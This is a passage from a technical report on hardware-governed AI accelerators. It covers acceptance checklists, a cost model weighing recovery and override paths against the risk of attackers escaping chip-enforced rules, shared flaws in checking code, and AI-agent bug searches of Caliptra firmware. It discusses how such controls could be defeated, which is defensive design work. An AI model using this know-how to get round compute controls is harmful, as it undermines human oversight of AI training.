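Test equipment can also give false confidence. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a Calendar outage that extensive testing didn't prevent because the tests didn't follow the same path as real use. A few production chips should therefore go through the complete procedure with the real keys, perhaps once a year. A one-minute licence extension would test almost all of the procedure and give an attacker very little.

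### Acceptance checklist

The auditor should choose the chips and the timing. A failed check should block acceptance until the operator or authority has corrected the cause and the auditor has repeated the test.

| When | Check | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| After each override | Request a fresh attestation from every chip on the override list | Each shows approved firmware and rules, no override or debug flag, and no unused challenge; missing chips get no new licence |
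| After each override | Recompute the cumulative measurements from the logs | They match, contain only expected versions, and any power loss has an explanation |
| After each override | Submit a forbidden sample job to randomly chosen chips | Every chip refuses it |
| After each override | Compare the chips' accepted keys with the authority's list | No exposed key remains |
| After each override | Compare verified work and idle time with total capacity | The gap is within the agreed margin |
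| After each override | Compare the chips' override counts with the published notices | The numbers agree |
| Every year | Lock a random sample and restore it without the usual experts | Every chip recovers within the promised time |
| Every year | Send a repair image to the whole fleet for verification only | Every chip verifies it within the promised time |
| Every year | Give test devices tokens with one fault each: no signatures, too few signers, one signer counted twice, wrong device, used challenge, excessive allowance | The devices refuse every token and log the reason |
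| Every year | Let a short override run out on a test device | Enforcement resumes without anyone's help |
| Every year | Give a production chip a token signed with test keys | The chip refuses it |
| Every year | Contact the key holders unannounced with one valid and one fraudulent drill request | Enough sign the valid request in time, and too few sign the fraudulent one |
| Every year | Trace every token issued for drills | Each was used as planned or is now invalid, and each use raised an alert |

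## How many ways back in a governed chip can afford

The drills in section 7 show how often a repair fails, but they give much less evidence of how often an attacker could use the same recovery path to escape the rules. Each extra path makes an honest operator less likely to be stuck with dead chips, but it also gives a dishonest operator another target. In a simple model with the inputs used below, the best number of paths is one or two. The model only makes sense if the designer counts pieces of checking code and groups of key holders.

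### A model of the trade-off

Suppose a chip has n ways back from a lockdown, counting both recovery paths and overrides. Over the chip's working life, attackers break each path with probability q. Each path fails with probability r when an honest operator needs it. Assume for now that these events are independent.

If a chip has n independent recovery paths and an attacker can break each with probability q, the attacker defeats the rules with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, because one weak path is enough. A locked chip stays stranded only if every path fails the honest operator, which happens with probability rⁿ, where r is the probability that a given path fails.

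Stranding only matters if the chip locks down in the first place, which the model gives a 5% chance. Attackers don't have to wait for an accident, because they can cause a lockdown themselves, so the model doesn't reduce q in the same way. If defeat and stranding each cost 100 units, the expected loss is:

100 × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] + 100 × 0.05 × rⁿ

With r at 10%, the formula gives these losses:

| Number of paths | Expected loss if q = 2% | Expected loss if q = 0.2% |
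|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 0.60 |

One recovery path is best at q = 2%, and two are best at q = 0.2%. All the inputs are illustrative because nobody has run a fleet of governed chips long enough to measure any of them.

### What changes the best number

Going from n paths to n + 1 raises the chance of defeat by q(1 − q)ⁿ and lowers the chance of stranding by 0.05 × rⁿ × (1 − r). If defeat and stranding are equally bad, the extra path is worth adding only if the increase is smaller than the decrease. With r at 10%, the first path is worth adding if q is below 4.5%, the second if q is below about 0.45%, and the third if q is below about 0.045%. The threshold falls about tenfold each time because each path removes 90% of the stranding risk that remained before it was added.

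The best number of paths depends on how bad defeat is compared with stranding. If defeat is ten times as bad, all three thresholds fall by a factor of ten. The chip should then have no way back at q = 2%, and one path instead of two at q = 0.2%. People who think an unrestricted training run could be catastrophic and people who mainly worry about idle data centres will therefore disagree about the number of paths even if they agree about the engineering.

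Making a lockdown less severe has a similar effect. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic, because many threats don't require one and it disrupts other work on the same machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposed mechanisms, describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a licence drops to 1% of its performance. In a fleet of 20,000 accelerators, that leaves the equivalent of 200, which might be enough for a hospital's most urgent work. If throttling cut the loss from stranding from 100 to 10, one path would be best at q = 0.2%, with an expected loss of 0.25. But throttling needs a working guarantee processor, so it helps when a licence expires, not when the chip fails to boot.

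Testing an existing path can also be better than adding another. At q = 0.2%, a single path that fails 1% of the time gives a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for two paths that each fail 10% of the time. An operator who can reach a 1% failure rate through the recovery drills in section 7 should do so before asking for a second path.

The model also assumes that a chip with no way back in is perfectly secure, which is optimistic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judges that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, partly because most manufacturers appear not to have leading outside experts attack their designs. If attackers already have a 50% chance of getting in some other way, a new path with q = 2% adds only one percentage point to their chances. An extra path does less harm on a badly protected chip, but only because the chip's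 rules are already easy to escape.

### Shared and separate checkers

The assumption that paths are independent is the weakest part of the model. Every path has a carrier, such as a management controller or a technician's laptop, and a checker, the code that decides whether to accept what arrives. Two paths with different carriers may share a checker, in which case they are not independent. If the chip verifies everything itself, as recommended in section 4, breaking a carrier gives an attacker no new permissions, so q depends only on the checker. A failure in either part can still prevent an honest operator from using the path.

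Suppose a carrier fails 8% of the time and a checker fails 2% of the time. A path with one of each then fails 9.8% of the time, close to the 10% above. There are several ways to add a second carrier and a second checker:

| Arrangement | Chance of defeat | Chance of stranding after a lockdown | Loss if q = 2% | Loss if q = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One carrier, one checker | q | 9.8% | 2.5 | 0.69 |
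| Two carriers, one shared checker | q | 2.6% | 2.1 | 0.33 |
| Two carriers, each with its own checker | About 2q | 1.0% | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| Two carriers, two checkers that must both accept | q² | 4.6% | 0.27 | 0.23 |

If both carriers share a checker, adding the second carrier removes most of the risk of stranding and adds almost no risk of defeat. The remaining risk of stranding is mainly the 2% chance that the checker fails, which blocks both paths. Giving each carrier its own checker removes most of that 2% but doubles the attacker's opportunities. With these figures, the second checker is worth adding only if q is below about 0.08%.

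Reliability engineers call a failure like the shared checker's a common-cause failure. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, such a failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever lets that cause affect several components. Two recovery paths that use different cables and servers can still be coupled by 200 lines of shared signature-checking code. Lagos and Ávila (2026), writing about systems in general in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, note that two systems with the same number of failed parts can have very different amounts of useful life left, depending on which parts failed. A chip can still recover after losing three of its four carriers, but not after losing its only checker.

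A designer counting recovery paths should count checkers and authorities rather than cables. An authority is any group whose signatures are enough to get a chip running. Two checkers that accept the same five signatures depend on one authority, so a thief with those five keys defeats both, and both are useless if the key holders can't be reached. One checker that accepts signatures from either of two groups has two authorities, and an attacker can choose which one to target.

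If a new port needs its own driver in the boot ROM, a designer should count that driver as another checker. The driver does no checking itself, but it handles an attacker's data before any signature check. The flaws in the Tegra X1 and in Apple's processors (section 3) were in this kind of code.

### Checkers that must agree

The last row of the table looks much better than the others, especially when q is high. If two checkers must both accept a message, an attacker has to break both. Petrie takes this idea furthest in his off-switch design, which uses thousands of separate security blocks. He points out that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip, whereas attackers normally need to succeed only once. He also suggests building the blocks to several designs with different cryptography, including some that use no cryptography, so that finding one flaw doesn't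 defeat them all. But someone who steals the key that authorises licences still gets past every block that accepts it.

Petrie and Aarne mention a design in which a chip contains three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follows the majority. They warn that this may make it easier to sabotage chips through a single compromised processor. The danger is clearest when all the processors have to agree, because any one of them can then block approval.

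The q² in the table depends on the two checkers having different flaws, but separately written software often shares flaws. In a well-known 1986 experiment, 27 programmers at two universities each independently wrote a program to decide when to launch a missile interceptor, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with AI coding agents, in which 48 versions in three programming languages were tested on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

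Combining versions still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a majority vote among three. But if the failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortfall across 224 programming problems and twelve AI models. Voting among five versions achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have given, and voting among versions from a single model achieved less than 30%.

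These experiments used ordinary test inputs, not attackers searching for a weakness, so their figures don't apply directly here. They still suggest treating q² as a best case. If half of all flaws were common to both checkers, the loss in the last row at q = 2% would rise from 0.27 to about 1.2, still lower than in the other three rows.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The same could easily happen with override tokens. The documentation of Caliptra's debug unlock left out a comparison that the code needed (section 5), and two teams following it faithfully might both have omitted that comparison. Reviewing the specification may therefore do more to keep failures independent than hiring a second team.

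### Weighting each path by what it permits

The model sets the damage from every defeat at 100, but an attacker who breaks a licence extension gains much less than one who breaks a full suspension. A better estimate is the sum of each path's q multiplied by the damage an attacker could do through that path.

According to the figures in section 7, a 72-hour suspension on 20,000 accelerators provides about 5% of the operations that a training limit of 10²⁶ allows. If the chips enforce the time limit, breaking this override once might warrant a weight of 10 rather than 5, because the operator could add the work to a training run that began elsewhere. An override without a time limit would warrant the full 100.

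The weight should reflect what an attacker gets when the checker breaks, which may be far more than the path was designed to permit. Suppose a boot ROM checks licence extensions, and an overflow in that code lets an attacker run any program. The path then has a weight of 100, even though it was meant to grant only three extra days. For the weight to be low, some other part of the chip has to limit what the checking code can do. The meter could be built to add no more than three days however the request arrives, and the circuit that blocks the AI chip could take no input from the checker.

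Hardware limits of this kind should take up little of a chip. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Petrie estimates that a complete security block, with its own signature check and usage meter, needs fewer than 40,000.

### How likely is a checker to break?

No public figure for q exists, but researchers have been finding flaws in comparable code. The largest recent search is the Mjolnir study of November 2026, which found some of the Caliptra bugs in section 5. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to search three open-source roots of trust: Caliptra, OpenTitan (used in Chromebooks) and OpenPRoT (firmware that checks a server's other components before letting them start).

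One agent first summarises the project's design and what each part is supposed to trust. Other agents read the source files one at a time and propose bugs. A reviewer agent rejects proposals that the code doesn't support, and another agent tries to write a test that triggers each remaining bug using the project's own tools. The reviewer then checks that the test runs the real code and not an altered copy.

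The agents searched 72,200 lines of code, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. The number of distinct bugs is probably lower, because 37 of the 64 came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware and MacDonald and colleagues didn't remove duplicates between scans.

A scan of that firmware cost between $7.62 and $180.03, depending on the AI model, and took between six minutes and about two hours. A million dollars is a small sum for anyone who owns thousands of AI accelerators, and it would buy more than 5,500 scans even at the highest price.

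The study has several limits. The agents ran their tests on simulated hardware and software stand-ins, never on finished chips. When more than one maintainer judged the same Caliptra finding, they agreed only about half the time, mainly because one gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug on its own. In a separate test, the better of two models found only 17 of 34 known Caliptra bugs. Over five scans with one model, 16 of the 25 issues it reported appeared in only one scan, so someone who kept scanning would probably keep finding more.

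Defenders can run the same searches, and three projects already use the tool to check proposed changes to their code. This may well favour the defender when firmware can be updated. But the manufacturer of a boot ROM has to finish searching before production, while attackers can keep searching for as long as the chips are in use, with better AI models each year. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that replacing accelerators every few years helps, because attackers have to start again on a corrected design. A treaty that keeps old chips in service for a decade would lose that benefit.

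### Bugs in the code that lets things in

The 34 known bugs were all in a March 2026 version of Caliptra's core firmware, and the project fixed them between April and October. Ten of them affected files containing the code for firmware activation, update resets or debug unlock, which are the parts of Caliptra most like a governed chip's recovery and override mechanisms.

The count depends slightly on the rule for including bugs. Counting bugs whose descriptions mention an update, an activation or a debug unlock also gives 10, though only 8 bugs meet both rules. Twelve bugs meet at least one rule, and adding bugs in the code that verifies firmware images brings the total to 14.

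The 10 bugs found by file involve four of the 201 source files in the firmware that MacDonald and colleagues scanned, so about 2% of the files account for 29% of the known bugs. Those files may be longer than average, and people looking for security flaws probably read them more closely. Even so, it seems hard to avoid mistakes in code that decides whether to accept new firmware or open a debug port.

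Ten out of 34 is not a rate of exploitation, so 29% is not a suitable value for q in the model. MacDonald and colleagues count a bug if the code fails to enforce a security goal or omits a required protection, even if nobody has demonstrated an attack. Some of the bugs help an attacker only in combination with another flaw. Others, like the watchdog timer that kept running after a debug unlock, mainly harm honest users and would raise r instead of q. The list also includes only bugs that somebody found and fixed, and it doesn't count attempted attacks or compromised chips.

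*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), the older human review by NCC Group mentioned in section 3, found a high-risk flaw in the boot ROM's image verification. Another part of the chip could interfere with the hashing hardware so that Caliptra verified a clean image and then loaded a malicious one. The project fixed the flaw within weeks, but three of the 34 bugs from 2026 also allowed data to change between the check and its use. Fixing the mistake in one place evidently didn't stop programmers from repeating it elsewhere, and Supermicro needed three rounds of patches for a single signature check (section 4).

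A reasonable q also depends on whether the attacker fears discovery (section 1). A q of 0.2% might be defensible for a company that would face prosecution at home, but even 2% looks too low for a state prepared to attack its own chips openly.

The second independent path in the basic model needs a q below 0.45%, meaning attackers would break fewer than one such design in 220. Caliptra has had more public scrutiny than most, yet nothing in its record supports that much confidence in new code. Evidence about override authorities is even scarcer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no prototype exists for controlling training runs through signatures from several parties, and that basic questions remain open, such as what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. A first-generation chip should therefore have one checker with the power to release it, and any additions should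 have strictly limited powers.

### Comparing three whole designs

The earlier sections suggest a candidate design with four parts:

- An automatic fallback starts the repair-only image from section 2.
- A recovery mode accepts images signed with the ordinary keys.
- One override authority can extend a licence by a few days or suspend a single named rule for a limited amount of use.
- The management controller carries messages and approves nothing.

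The fallback, the recovery mode and the override all use the same chain of checking code. A flaw in the override's part of that code is a separate risk, because the other designs might not have that flaw.

One alternative has the same fallback and recovery mode but no override. Another has three override authorities, perhaps one for each of three governments. Each authority has its own checker and can suspend all the rules without a time limit.

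To compare the three designs, suppose the 5% chance of lockdown consists of 2% for a boot failure, 2% for a faulty rule and 1% for licences expiring while the licensing service can't issue new ones. Carriers and checkers fail as often as before. The ordinary checker has the same q in every design, and each override authority adds another q. Abuse of the candidate's override counts as a loss of 10, and any other defeat counts as a loss of 100. The totals leave out risks that all three designs share, such as theft of the keys that sign rulesets.

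| Design | Loss if q = 0.2% | Loss if q = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 1.45 | 3.25 |
| Candidate | 0.42 | 2.40 |
| Candidate, if breaking the override frees the chip completely | 0.60 | 4.16 |
| Three unlimited override authorities | 0.85 | 7.82 |

The design without an override does worse mainly because the licensing service could fail permanently. Every chip would then eventually stop, and new firmware couldn't restart them (section 1). This case contributes 1.0 to the design's loss. The candidate cuts that to 0.1, but only if its override authority can act without the licensing service. If the same people or computers run both, they may fail together, and the override would add risk without much protection.

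In the candidate design, the rule authority can sign a correction to a faulty rule, and the override can suspend the rule while operators wait for the correction. The design with three override authorities would almost never leave an operator locked out after a faulty rule or an expired licence, but the first override already removes most of that risk. The second and third mainly add ways to escape the rules.

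The third row is the strongest argument against the candidate. If a flaw in the override's code gives an attacker complete control, and q is 2%, the candidate is worse than having no override. Its advantage therefore depends on the hardware limits described above. A manufacturer that can't build those limits, and can't show that its code is much better than Caliptra's, should leave the override out or require two different checkers to accept every token.

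None of the designs can restore a chip after a tamper response. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even a small rate of false alarms becomes a serious operational problem across thousands of chips. At one false alarm per thousand chips per year, an operator with 20,000 accelerators would lose 20 of them a year.

The candidate also has one checker that every chip depends on, so a single flaw could let a whole fleet escape the rules or leave it locked. Buying chips of two different designs would limit the damage to honest operators from a fault that locks their chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends such diversity against attackers too, since a flaw in one design would expose only some of the chips. Diversity is less reliable for that purpose, because some of the chips may be enough for a forbidden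 training run, and operators who wanted to escape the rules could buy only the flawed design.

A manufacturer can correct some wrong guesses about q later. If the repair image contains the override's checking code, the authority can add an override to chips in use by signing a new image, provided the chips already have the hardware limits. But nobody can remove a way back from a boot ROM after production. With so little evidence, it is safer to ship chips with too few ways back and add one later.
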